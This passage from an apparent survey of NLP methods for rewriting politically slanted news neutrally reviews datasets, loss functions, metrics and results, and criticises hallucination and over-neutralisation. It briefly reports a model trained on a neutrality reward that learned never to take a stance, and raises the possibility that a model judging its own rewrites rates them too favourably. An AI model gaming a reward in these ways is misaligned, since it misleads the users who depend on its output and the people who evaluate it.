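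$$Y = \text{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\text{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

Each row of $X$ is a vector representing the content of one event, and $\hat{A}$ records which events are connected. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ mixes each event's vector with those of its neighbours, so the network's output for an event depends partly on the events connected to it. $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are learned, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the softmax produces the probabilities of keeping and deleting each event.

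The researchers scored the networks by F1, which combines the share of a network's events that match the centre article with the share of the centre article's events that the network covers. The merged and pruned networks reached 59.1, compared with 48.6 for the left articles and 50.4 for the right. A simpler pruning model that ignored the connections reached 56.7, so the pruning decision seems to depend mostly on the content of each sentence. In effect, the system learns what centre outlets tend to leave out, which may include important facts.

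### What the centre headline adds

The rewriter's training treats the centre headline as a correct merger of the left and right headlines, but the centre headline can contain details that neither of them mentions. The researchers illustrate a triplet with AllSides' *Did Police Respond Appropriately to the Uvalde Shooting?* (2022), a roundup of coverage of a Texas school shooting. AllSides lists the *Texas Tribune* headline, *Authorities took an hour to stop Uvalde gunman* (2022), as coming from the left. *Newsweek* supplied the centre headline and the *New York Post* the one from the right. The table adds two more triplets from the AllSides data, one printed in *NeuS* and the other by Bang and colleagues.

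| Story | Left | Right | Centre | Detail only in the centre headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uvalde shooting | Authorities took an hour to stop Uvalde gunman | Police waited to enter Texas school as shooter went on killing spree | Texas Police Couldn't Stop Salvador Ramos Before Uvalde School Shooting | The gunman's name |
| Portland shooting | Suspect in killing of right-wing protester fatally shot during arrest | Portland's Antifa-supporting gunman appeared to target victim, police say | Suspect in Patriot Prayer Shooting Killed by Police | The name of the group, Patriot Prayer |
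| Elections for governor | The 3 biggest governor races to watch in 2020 | Meet the Highest-Polling Libertarian Gubernatorial Candidate in the Country | 11 States Are Choosing Their Governor On Tuesday | The number of states and the day |

A model trained on the third triplet can lower its loss by making "11 States" more probable, although nothing in its input supports that number. From many such examples, it can learn that a good headline often contains a specific name or figure. When it later merges two sentences that lack one, it may insert a plausible guess. The researchers do not report how often centre headlines add details that are missing from the input.

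The Uvalde triplet has a second problem. The main point of both the left and right headlines is that police were slow to confront the gunman, but the centre headline leaves out the delay. "Couldn't stop" also suggests inability, whereas "waited" describes a choice. AllSides noted that day that police had given contradictory accounts and that the timeline was unclear, so a definitive headline would have been difficult to write. Still, the headline that the training method would treat as neutral is the most lenient towards the police.

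A model can raise its ROUGE-L score by copying these habits. Suppose a rewriter produced "Police took an hour to stop Uvalde school gunman", which the two inputs fully support. This output shares four words in the same order with the centre headline and would score 42 if precision and recall count equally. The output "Texas police couldn't stop Salvador Ramos" would score 75, even though it omits the delay and names a man neither input names. The reported average of 32.96 is therefore weak evidence of how well the rewriter merges facts.

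The triplet about elections for governor also shows how training differs from use. The system is supposed to merge two reports of one event, but a headline about three races for governor and a headline about a Libertarian candidate do not report the same event. Such a pair does not combine naturally into a single sentence that the model could learn from.

### How the arousal score works

To measure lexical bias, the researchers adapted the arousal score from *NeuS*. It uses a dictionary in which people's ratings place each word on scales from 0 to 1. Valence runs from negative to positive, and arousal from calm to stirring. The calculation has three steps:

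1. List the distinct words in the output and remove any that also occur in the centre text.
2. Keep only clearly positive words, with a valence above 0.65, and clearly negative ones, with a valence below 0.35.
3. Add up the arousal ratings of the positive words and of the negative words separately.

If $S$ is the set of words in the output, $C$ the set in the centre text, and $v(w)$ and $a(w)$ the valence and arousal of a word $w$, the two scores are

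$$A_+ = \sum_{\substack{w \in S \setminus C \\ v(w) > 0.65}} a(w), \qquad A_- = \sum_{\substack{w \in S \setminus C \\ v(w) < 0.35}} a(w).$$

In an invented example, the centre text is "Police clear protesters from square" and the output is "Police attack peaceful protesters in square, killing one". After the first step, "attack", "peaceful", "in", "killing" and "one" remain. "Attack" and "killing" both have a valence of 0.1 and an arousal of 0.9, while "peaceful" has a valence of 0.9 and an arousal of 0.1. The other two words are neither positive nor negative. The positive score is therefore 0.1, and the negative score is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

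A careful editor might change "attack" to "clear", which would halve the negative score to 0.9. Deleting "killing one" would also halve it, so the score does not distinguish between softening a verb and removing the mention of a death.

Some stories are grim however neutrally a journalist reports them, so the first step is meant to stop a report of a bombing from counting as biased because it contains the word "bombing". The score's creators showed people 50 pairs of machine-written summaries and asked which summary in each pair was more biased. The majority choice agreed with the score in 80 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. This supports using the score to compare summaries of the same story, but the test did not cover networks of events or single merged sentences.

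### What the lower scores show

*Open-Domain Event Graph Induction for Mitigating Framing Bias* reports the following averages for the test stories. To test the rewriter's contribution, the researchers also ran a version of the system without it, which picked one of the two matched sentences at random instead of merging them.

| Network of events | Positive arousal | Negative arousal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
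| Left article | 10.97 | 6.31 | 17.28 |
| Right article | 8.96 | 5.20 | 14.16 |
| Merged, without the rewriter | 7.75 | 4.49 | 12.24 |
| Merged, with the rewriter | 6.12 | 3.60 | 9.72 |

The left and right sums average 15.72, and the full system lowers this by 6.00. Without the rewriter, the system still lowers it by 3.48, to 12.24. The rewriter accounts for the other 2.52, a further reduction of about 21 per cent.

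The fall in arousal scores is good evidence that the rewriter removes some emotive words, but it may do so because it writes shorter sentences. Each score is a sum that is not adjusted for length, so cutting words at random would also lower it. Shortening every sentence from 25 words to 20 without regard to slant should lower both scores by roughly a fifth, and the actual falls were 21 per cent for positive arousal and 20 per cent for negative. A model that learned to write from headlines may well produce short sentences, and the researchers do not compare the lengths of its inputs and outputs.

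An earlier study, *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021), measured bias differently, as the share of outputs that still contained at least one passage that annotators had marked as biased. A summariser that usually wrote a single sentence had the lowest share, 6 per cent, but recovered only 8 per cent of the words in the centre article. The researchers attributed its low bias score to its short outputs, so they multiplied the share of outputs without marked passages by the share of words recovered. This prevented a system from scoring well just by writing very little.

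Resembling the centre article also improves the arousal score directly, because the score doesn't penalise words that appear in that article. If the centre outlet writes "slaughtered", the merged sentence can repeat it without a penalty, but a milder negative word that the centre article doesn't use would be penalised. The system learned its wording from centre headlines and its selection of events from centre articles, so a score based on the same outlets partly measures whether the training worked.

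The researchers did not check whether each merged sentence kept the facts of its two sources. Their closest measure counts two events as a match if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.5, a loose test that a sentence could pass with a wrong number or a missing attribution. Merging with the rewriter left fewer emotive words than picking one of the two sentences at random, but we don't know how many facts were lost or changed.

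### Merging whole articles

Other researchers have used the AllSides triplets to train models that write a short neutral summary of three articles. The models take the left, right and centre articles as input, and the training target is a summary by AllSides staff instead of a centre outlet's text. Details found only in the centre article are therefore in the input, which removes one source of unsupported additions.

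*NeuS* builds on the observation that a headline often captures an article's slant. Its BART model writes a neutral title $T$ first and then the summary $A$. Since the decoder always takes account of what it has already written, this amounts to

$$p(T, A \mid X) = p(T \mid X)\,p(A \mid T, X),$$

where $X$ contains the titles and texts of all three articles. The idea is that choosing a neutral title should steer the summary towards a neutral account. The researchers shuffled the order of the articles so that the model could not learn to rely on whichever came first.

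Bang and colleagues added a second training task. Besides writing the neutral summary, their model learns to produce the right-leaning article from the left-leaning one and vice versa:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{summary}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{polar}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{summary}}$ is low when the model assigns high probability to the staff-written summary, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{polar}}$ is low when it assigns high probability to the opposing article, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. The aim is to make the model focus on what the two sides share. The best version was trained on the pairs of articles whose vocabularies differed most, a difference the researchers took as a sign of informational bias. Training in only one direction worked less well.

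Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NeutraSum*, added two objectives that act on the model's internal vectors. One of them is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ED}} = \big|\,\text{sim}(h_L, h) - \text{sim}(h_R, h)\,\big|,$$

where $h$ is the encoder's average vector for the three input articles, while $h_L$ and $h_R$ are average vectors for left-leaning and right-leaning articles from another dataset. It is zero when $h$ is equally similar to both. The other objective pulls $h$ towards the vector of the staff-written summary and away from the partisan articles.

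| Text or system | Arousal (sum) | BLEU | Faithfulness (FeQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input articles | 10.40 | 8.27 | – |
| General multi-article summariser | 8.61 | 4.24 | 21.06% |
| BART fine-tuned on AllSides, without titles | 2.85 | 11.67 | 58.50% |
| *NeuS*, title first | 2.53 | 12.05 | 45.95% |
| Polarity minimisation (Bang and colleagues) | 1.78 | 9.31 | not reported |
| *NeutraSum* | not reported | 11.99 | not reported |

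These arousal scores are not comparable with those for networks of events, because the texts are shorter and the staff-written summary replaces the centre text. FeQA automatically measures hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support. It generates questions about a summary and checks whether the same answers can be found in the source, so a higher score is better.

Writing the title first reduced arousal by only 0.32, while faithfulness fell by more than 12 points. Part of this fall may reflect less copying, since a copied sentence is faithful by definition. In one example, the version without titles copied a right-leaning article's remark that the Russia inquiry was "a waste of time and taxpayer money", which is faithful to the source but slanted. The title-first version calmly reported a request for documents but attributed it to the House intelligence committee, whereas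 the left-leaning source named the judiciary committee. The researchers present this output as an example of more neutral framing, and the arousal score does not measure this kind of error.

Bang and colleagues reduced arousal by a further 30 per cent compared with *NeuS*. (They report 7 per cent because they measure the gain against the score of the input articles.) In a test of 30 pairs of summaries, people judged the new model's version less biased in 53 per cent and equally biased in 23 per cent. The researchers mention the risk of hallucination but did not measure it. Their method makes this risk a particular concern because the right-leaning article contains facts that are missing from the left-leaning one, so a model that learns to produce one from the other must learn to write things its input does not support. Luo and colleagues similarly object that articles on the same event often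 contain different facts and so do not map neatly onto each other.

One published output also shows that merging can lose facts. The left and centre headlines reported that officers had used tear gas on protesters before President Trump visited a church, while the right-leaning headline described Trump's homage to a church "burned in riots". The best model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests". Bang and colleagues praise the choice of "protests" over "riots", but the output is mostly the right-leaning account in milder words. It omits the tear gas, which two of the three inputs mentioned, and the "dispersal of protesters", which appeared in the reference headline.

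*NeutraSum* improves mainly in recall. Its summaries contain 52.9 per cent of the words in the staff-written ones, compared with about 36 per cent for *NeuS*. However, recall does not penalise length, and the full input articles would score 56.7 per cent. BLEU, which penalises irrelevant words, barely changed. The comparison is also uncertain because Luo and colleagues split the data differently from *NeuS*, yet their figures for the older systems mostly match those in *NeuS*.

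Luo and colleagues' evidence on bias is weaker still. They gave the models a political compass test, a questionnaire that places a respondent on an economic and a social axis based on answers to general political questions. This measures a model's stated opinions, not the slant of its summaries, and they acknowledge that it cannot assess attitudes to a specific event. The results also look unstable. The model scored 2.41 on the social axis with equal weights on the three objectives, but −3.74 with somewhat different weights.

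One sample summary, about a Texas abortion law, ends with the claim that supporters consider the law necessary to protect women's health, while opponents say it "does not go far enough". Neither statement appears in the input passages printed with the example, and the second is the opposite of what opponents of an abortion ban would normally argue. Luo and colleagues present the ending as a neutral account of both sides' attitudes. The staff-written summary for the same story describes how left and right outlets covered the law, so the model may have learned to mention both sides in a neutral text even when the input contains nothing about their views.

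### What a complete merge would require

All these systems decide what to keep while they decide how to word it, which makes lost facts hard to identify. *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* (2023) separates the two by studying merges that must keep everything. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the original sentences and $u$ is their union, then

$$u \models s_1, \qquad u \models s_2, \qquad s_1 + s_2 \models u,$$

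where $\models$ means that whoever accepts the text on the left must also accept the text on the right. The first two conditions prevent omissions and the third prevents additions. The union should also avoid repetition, so when one sentence has "Harvey" and the other "Francis Harvey", it keeps only the more specific name.

Neutralising cannot satisfy these conditions exactly. If "Trump pays homage to a church" becomes "Trump visits a church", the merged version does not entail the original. The conditions can still apply to the factual claims in each sentence, once someone has decided which parts are facts and which are slant.

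*NeuS* illustrates framing with headlines about US military aid to Ukraine. The left-leaning headline reported, citing officials, that Trump had ordered a hold on the aid days before calling Ukraine's president. In the right-leaning headline, the administration said that corruption concerns had delayed the aid, and it criticised a media "frenzy". A merge that kept all the claims might read: "Trump ordered a hold on military aid to Ukraine days before calling its president, officials say; the administration, which criticised the media coverage, said the delay was over corruption concerns." The centre headline included the hold and the call but omitted the attribution to officials and the administration's explanation. *NeuS* treats that explanation as a speculative addition that biases the report, but it was the government's stated reason, and leaving it out favours the other side.

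Attribution is difficult even without partisan slant. It was an issue in 12 of 50 sentence pairs the union researchers examined. They let annotators credit a combined statement to a named source if this seemed reasonable, even when the source had given only part of it. In political news, that could attribute one side's claim to the other. Annotators could also skip pairs whose sentences contradicted each other, for instance over whether a woman who was killed had 12 or 13 children. A merging rewriter for partisan news will often face such disagreements and needs to report who said what.

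The task was hard for the models of the time. Human evaluators rated 29.7 per cent of the best model's unions as fully correct, and 26 per cent contained a substantial error. A frequent mistake was attaching information to the wrong person or event. *NeutraSum* made a similar mistake in a summary about President Biden cancelling a trip to Chicago. The right-leaning article linked the cancellation to stalled talks on infrastructure legislation, but the summary linked it to a dispute over federal funding and the debt ceiling. The centre article had mentioned that dispute in a different context, and none of the source articles linked it to the cancellation.

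### Restoring what one side left out

The pruning step and the polarity objective both tend to treat information as suspect when only one side reports it. Lee and colleagues argue that informational bias often takes the form of an extra detail, so a lack of overlap between opposing articles is a useful warning sign. In their experiments, most of the bias the models removed was informational, while lexical bias stayed about as common as before. But a fact may also appear on only one side because the other side chose not to mention it.

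*Filling the Blanks* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2026) starts from this second possibility and tries to repair cherry-picking, which it defines as omitting important facts that support the opposing view. The system collects the statements that different outlets made about an event and uses a classifier to identify the important ones. If an article lacks an important statement, a large language model inserts it at a suitable point and leaves the original text unchanged.

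The classifier needs context from other coverage of the event. A BERT model given only the statement classified its importance correctly 62 per cent of the time, and adding 100 words from a neutral report raised this to 85 per cent. A summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning report worked about as well as a neutral report. This suggests that two partisan accounts together can show what matters in a story, which is encouraging for merging.

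To test the repairs, Jaradat and colleagues chose about 100 slanted articles that differed markedly from a neutral report on the same event. They added important statements found only in outlets on the opposing side. The average similarity between the articles and the neutral reports rose from 0.619 to 0.695. Adding almost any relevant material might have produced some of this increase, but human ratings also suggested improvement. Nine people rated 30 repaired articles, giving them an average of 3.5 out of 5 for balance of viewpoints and 4.1 for comprehensiveness. The comprehensiveness scale started at 3, so raters could not record a loss.

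Unlike a merging rewriter, this method leaves the loaded words in the original article, and the statements it adds may contain more of them. The two approaches could be combined, with one system restoring missing facts and another rewording the result. The order would matter because a pruning step like the one described above might delete the restored facts.

### "Centre" as a stand-in for neutral

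Jaradat and colleagues warn that their results depend on how neutral their neutral reports are. The paper on the merging rewriter also acknowledges that centre outlets are not free of framing bias, yet it uses centre texts to train the rewriter, label events for pruning and score the result. If centre outlets share a blind spot, each of these steps will reproduce it and the score will improve.

AllSides rates outlets, not individual sentences, so a centre label is weak evidence that any particular headline is neutral. In the Uvalde triplet, the left-leaning outlet's "took an hour to stop" is arguably the plainest description of what happened. The label is also relative to US politics, whereas Wikipedia's policy on due weight does not require a middle position.

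Lee and colleagues call their centre articles "weakly-labeled" targets, partly because there is no single correct way to write a neutral article. For testing, they used Fan and colleagues' collection but replaced its *New York Times* articles, which they considered too liberal to count as centre, with articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC. A different choice of centre outlets would have changed the standard by which they scored their models.

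AllSides staff can read all three articles before writing their own texts, which makes those texts a better target in one respect. The dataset includes a staff-written title for each triplet, which the merging rewriter could have used instead of the centre headline. But these titles do not always solve the problem. The one for the Uvalde story, "Did Police Respond Appropriately to the Uvalde Shooting?", avoids taking a side but does not mention the hour's delay.

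## Prompted and fine-tuned large language models as rewriters

A large language model can rewrite biased text from a prompt alone, without training on the Wikipedia pairs or AllSides triplets. A plain request often gives poor results, so researchers have tried more detailed prompts, loops that check the output, fine-tuning on pairs, and training on better and worse versions of the same rewrite. *Par-ITA* (Maggini, Fomsgaard and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on paragraphs from Italian political news.

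### Prompts and loops

A typical prompt gives the model a role and tells it what to remove and what to keep. Maggini and colleagues told their models to act as an expert journalist, remove any hyperpartisan, sarcastic or caricatured tone, and keep all the facts and the original meaning. The prompt also had room for three examples of slanted paragraphs with neutral versions, which can convey a standard that is hard to put into rules. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, OpenAI's o3-mini similarly received sample articles and their debiased versions.

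Developers often put the prompted model inside a loop like the one in *AutoJourn*, with a detector that picks out slanted passages and a check on each rewrite.

The detector largely determines what happens to text that was already neutral. Suppose 20 of an article's 100 sentences are slanted, and a detector catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the neutral ones. The rewriter then receives 16 slanted sentences and 8 neutral ones, so a third of its work is unnecessary and can only do harm. The other four slanted sentences stay unchanged. If one model does the detecting, rewriting and checking, it may also approve rewrites that contain the kinds of slant it tends to miss.

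### Building the Italian corpus

Maggini and colleagues took their material from a research competition on framing and persuasion techniques in news. A journalist and a doctoral student working on disinformation selected 825 hyperpartisan (one-sided or ideologically extreme) paragraphs. The slant could come from irony, sarcasm or cherry-picking as well as loaded words.

To save time, the researchers wanted a language model to draft the neutral versions. They tried three open models on a sample of 150 paragraphs. Mistral-Nemo left hyperpartisan language in 70 per cent of its outputs, and Llama-3.1-8B often answered in English. Qwen2.5-14B left it in only 13 per cent, so they chose that model.

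Qwen did much worse on the full set. The experts judged that 44.4 per cent of its neutral drafts fully succeeded, 27.8 per cent partly succeeded and 27.9 per cent failed. Common faults were leftover loaded terms, unchanged framing and unrecognised irony. The experts edited 67.8 per cent of the drafts, which must include some they had judged fully successful. Their edits also took the text further from the original. The average embedding similarity to the original, where 1 means identical in meaning, was 0.79 for Qwen's drafts and 0.75 for the edited versions.

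Qwen also wrote two more hyperpartisan versions of each paragraph. One was a paraphrase, and the other replaced the loaded expressions with similar or stronger ones. The experts corrected these too. In one example, the original says Italy is muddling through with the politician Luigi Di Maio, and the new versions say it is walking on a razor's edge or navigating by sight. The neutral version reads "Italy is struggling to manage the situation with Di Maio." This removes the metaphor but keeps the criticism, still without attributing it to anyone.

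Pairing all three hyperpartisan versions with the same neutral text gives 2,475 pairs, of which 1,986 are for training and 489 for testing. The corpus is less varied than one might expect from these numbers because it contains only 825 different neutral texts, and two-thirds of the slanted inputs began as machine output. Maggini and colleagues edited far more carefully than an automatic filter could, but the Wiki Neutrality Corpus has more than 70 times as many pairs.

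### Fine-tuning with a neutrality penalty

The researchers fine-tuned eight encoder-decoder models on the pairs. These were a base and a large version each of BART, the multilingual mT5, the Italian IT5 and FLAN-T5, which has extra training in following instructions. Besides plain fine-tuning, they tried adding a penalty for outputs that a classifier did not consider neutral enough:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - p_{\text{neutral}}).$$

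$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$ is the usual objective, which is low when the reference text is probable. The frozen classifier gives the probability $p_{\text{neutral}}$ that the output is neutral. If this probability is below the target $\tau$, the penalty is the shortfall multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, an output with a $p_{\text{neutral}}$ of 0.6 adds 0.1 to the loss. An output at 0.8 or above adds nothing, so making the text blander after it reaches the target does not reduce the penalty further.

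The penalty doesn't depend on the source paragraph, so an output that has lost every fact can also avoid it. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$ trains the model to keep the content.

The classifier's penalty may also be hard to learn from. Every few steps, the system turns the model's probabilities into words and passes them to the classifier. Training must calculate how a tiny change in the model's parameters would alter the penalty, but such a change usually leaves the chosen words exactly the same. Methods for estimating the effect exist, but Maggini and colleagues do not mention using one. Without one, the penalty would raise the loss without indicating how to improve the model.

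The results are consistent with the penalty having little or no effect. Average neutrality rose from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). These averages appear to leave out two of the eight models, including BART-base, whose neutrality rose from 0.33 to 0.73. The penalty may have helped BART-base, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

### Learning from better and worse rewrites

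Fine-tuning on pairs shows a model what a good rewrite looks like, but not what to avoid. Preference training supplies two rewrites of the same text, a better one $Y^+$ and a worse one $Y^-$. Maggini and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(Y^+ \mid X)}{p_0(Y^+ \mid X)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(Y^- \mid X)}{p_0(Y^- \mid X)}\right]\right).$$

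Here $p_0$ is the model before preference training, $p_\theta$ is the model as it learns, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss is 0.69 at the start, when both fractions equal 1, and falls as the better rewrite becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Since the loss depends only on the difference, training can also lower it by making both rewrites less probable, as long as the worse one falls further.

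What a model learns from this depends heavily on the worse rewrites. When the experts had edited one of Qwen's outputs, the edited text was the better version and the failed output the worse one. Such pairs are informative because the failed output is often a near miss. When the experts had accepted an output unchanged, the researchers made a worse version by damaging it artificially. They

- swapped the order of words;
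- inserted loaded adverbs such as "ovviamente" (obviously) and "incredibilmente" (incredibly);
- cut the text off at a random point;
- repeated words;
- masked words at random;
- deleted words at random.

Only the adverbs add slant. Truncation and deletion might teach the model not to drop content, but it can recognise scrambled or repetitive text without learning anything about neutrality.

The table compares plain fine-tuning with preference training for five of the eight models. A classifier supplied the neutrality scores, and the last column gives the embedding similarity between source and output.

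| Model | BLEU, plain → preference | Neutrality, plain → preference | Similarity to source, plain → preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 18.1 → 29.1 | 0.33 → 0.13 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| BART-large | 18.1 → 24.0 | 0.75 → 0.36 | 0.91 → 0.62 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 19.3 → 24.1 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.91 → 0.69 |
| mT5-base | 14.3 → 23.0 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.85 → 0.72 |
| IT5-large | 13.7 → 4.3 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.83 → 0.55 |

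Preference training raised BLEU in seven of the eight models, but neutrality fell in five. The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that DPO maximises neutrality in these models. BART-base has the highest BLEU score of all and the lowest neutrality, which is possible because an output can match most of the reference while keeping a few loaded words.

The choice of training pairs may explain part of the drop. The researchers write that they had better and worse versions "for each task". If this includes the tasks in which Qwen wrote new hyperpartisan versions, some of the preferred texts were hyperpartisan, and training would have rewarded slant.

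Similarity to the source fell in all eight models after preference training. Maggini and colleagues interpret this as a loss of meaning, but some of the fall may be desirable. Where the experts edited Qwen's draft, their neutral text had a similarity of only 0.75 to the original, so a model fine-tuned without preference training, at 0.91, may have changed too little. If preference training had corrected this, the outputs should have become more similar to the experts' reference texts. BART-base's outputs did, but most models' did not, and the average similarity to the reference texts fell from 0.72 to 0.66.

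*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more deliberate set of worse rewrites for DPO. Some preserve the meaning but keep the bias, some remove the bias but distort the meaning, and some keep the bias and distort the meaning. To tell all of these from a good rewrite, a model has to account for both slant and content. For news, the set might include one rewrite that keeps "reckless cuts" and another that drops the number of clinics the cuts closed.

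Rewarding a model only for neutrality can make it evasive. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model for answering users' questions that was trained to prefer any response GPT-5-mini classified as neutral. Up to 96 per cent of its answers were neutral, but the paper reports "extremely undesirable behavior" because the model had learned never to take a stance. Answering differs from rewriting, but a rewriter trained on such a signal could similarly learn to avoid saying anything definite.

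In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) had more success with only 300 examples, carefully written by people. Each contained a question on a sensitive topic, an answer, a neutrality rating and links to sources on the various views. The team then trained a small number of the model's parameters with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. They wanted answers that were more informative and diverse as well as more impartial, so saying little was a poor strategy. A rewriter has less freedom because it cannot add views from other sources to make a text more informative.

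### Large prompted models and small fine-tuned ones

Maggini and colleagues also tested 11 large language models. They fine-tuned six smaller models but only prompted the five with 27 to 72 billion parameters, because their hardware could not fine-tune models that large. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of model size and training.

For the smaller models, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

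$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

$W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, and $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ was 16 and $\alpha$ was 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this rank means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Two experts rated 50 outputs from each model on a scale from 1 to 5 that covered both neutrality and the preservation of content.

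| Model | Method | BLEU | Neutrality | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | Prompt | 8.1 | 1.00 | 3.96 |
| Qwen3-30B | Prompt | 9.4 | 0.98 | 3.42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompt | 12.8 | 0.94 | 3.10 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Prompt | 6.8 | 0.98 | 2.52 |
| Apertus-70B | Prompt | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.64 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 16.3 | 0.91 | 3.24 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 16.6 | 0.92 | 3.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Fine-tuned | 13.3 | 0.91 | 3.10 |
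| Gemma3-4B | Fine-tuned | 11.0 | 0.89 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fine-tuned | 10.8 | 0.92 | 2.84 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | Fine-tuned | 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The prompted models all scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on neutrality, yet their human ratings ranged from 1.64 to 3.96. Llama3.3-70B and Apertus-70B sometimes removed most of the original information, an error known as over-neutralisation. Apertus also produced the same neutral paragraph several times. Other outputs avoided partisan language by leaving out specifics.

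Individual ratings varied by about 1.5 points around each average, so an average over 50 outputs is uncertain by roughly 0.4 points in either direction. Gemma3-27B's lead over the fine-tuned models looks real, but the five fine-tuned models that worked at all are too close to rank with confidence. Fine-tuning made a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters about as good as a typical prompted model several times its size, but not as good as the best prompted model.

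BLEU may favour Qwen models here. Qwen2.5-14B drafted all the neutral texts, and the experts left about a third of its drafts unchanged, so the references probably contain some of its typical wording. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest BLEU of the prompted models, but human raters placed it sixth of the 11.

The human ratings do not cover the eight encoder-decoder models, and the researchers did not try DPO on large language models. The study therefore cannot show whether experts would prefer the output of a preference-trained rewriter.

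### Removing racial bias from crime reports

In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a detect-and-rewrite pipeline for crime news. They collected more than 30,000 articles published between 2013 and 2023 by CNN, Fox News, *Newsweek*, the *Daily Beast* and the *Washington Times*, and split them into 552,883 paragraphs. A language model scored each paragraph 0 for little or no bias, 1 for moderate bias or 2 for extreme bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rewrote the paragraphs that scored 1 or 2.

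The researchers compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two small Llama models as detectors. Five people rated each test paragraph. GPT-4o mini matched the raters' majority score in 92.5 per cent of cases, and its Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 was the highest of the six models.

Although the paper discusses loaded language, selective framing and omission, the detector's prompt tells it to look only for bias against racial or religious groups and ignore everything else. A paragraph that was grossly unfair to a mayor or a political party could therefore score 0 and stay unchanged.

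The researchers tried three sets of rewriting instructions. In the basic set, they told the model to remove racial bias and keep the events, context and verified facts. In another, they added rules for quotations, telling the model to paraphrase the biased parts and not to alter the words of a direct quote. In the strictest set, they also told the model to use abstract language about charged incidents and motives.

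| Instructions | No bias left, human raters (moderate / extreme) | No bias left, GPT-4o mini (moderate / extreme) | Similarity to original, human raters (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55.2% / 32.1% | 84.4% / 74.4% | 0.629 |
| With rules for quotations | 55.4% / 44.2% | 84.8% / 72.0% | 0.712 |
| Strictest | 56.4% / 44.8% | 90.0% / 86.4% | 0.643 |

All three versions reduced average bias, but human raters still found some in more than half of the extremely biased paragraphs. The rules for quotations helped most with these paragraphs, probably because much of the extreme language was in quotations. Adding the strictest rules barely improved the human ratings but greatly improved GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini may have rated the rewrites more favourably because they were its own. The human raters may also have noticed kinds of bias that the model was instructed to ignore.

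The strictest version contradicts itself. It requires the model to keep all factual information, but suggests replacing a report that someone used racial slurs against a group with one that the person "made inappropriate comments". The new wording omits what the person did and whom it affected. Kuo and colleagues justify changing quotations by assuming that the tool is for readers who are sensitive to biased language from any source. In a newspaper report of a hate crime, this rule would remove the central fact.

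Paragraphs that scored 0 never reached the rewriter, so an accurate detector keeps most neutral text from being changed. The results do not show what GPT-4o mini would do to a neutral paragraph that the detector flagged by mistake.

### Scoring and rewriting 126 sentences

Daftary used an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, in a pipeline with Identify, Rewrite and Evaluate phases. The 126 test sentences came from 11 news outlets across the political spectrum, chosen with the help of bias ratings from Ad Fontes Media. The model scored framing, emotional language and "us versus them" language.

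In sentences with a high total bias score, rewriting reduced the three kinds of bias by 79, 69 and 78 per cent. Selection may explain part of this fall, because some sentences score high partly through error and would tend to score lower the next time even if nobody had changed them. But selection alone is unlikely to explain reductions this large. Human participants also found less bias in the rewrites, judging the original more biased 356 times and the rewrite more biased 90 times.

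Participants also found the originals more engaging, choosing them 90 times to 48. Daftary concludes that the model should flag passages and suggest changes for a human editor instead of working alone. The reported reductions cover only high-bias sentences, so they don't show whether the rewriter would have left neutral sentences intact.

### UnBias-Plus and text that was already neutral

The Vector Institute (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, released a free tool called UnBias-Plus in June 2026 for newsrooms, human resources departments and other users. According to the institute's *FAQ*, the developers fine-tuned the tool's models on English news articles in which experts had marked the biased passages and people had written neutral versions.

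UnBias-Plus uses one model to both detect and rewrite biased text, instead of a pipeline with a separate detector. The model decides whether a text is biased, marks the biased phrases, and gives each one a type of bias, a severity, an explanation and a replacement. It also rewrites the whole text. Because each phrase has its own replacement, an editor can accept one change and reject another, much as a user of MODULAR could override its choice of words.

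*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) tested two fine-tuned Qwen models on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from BABE, a collection of expert-labelled news sentences. GPT-4o mini judged the results.

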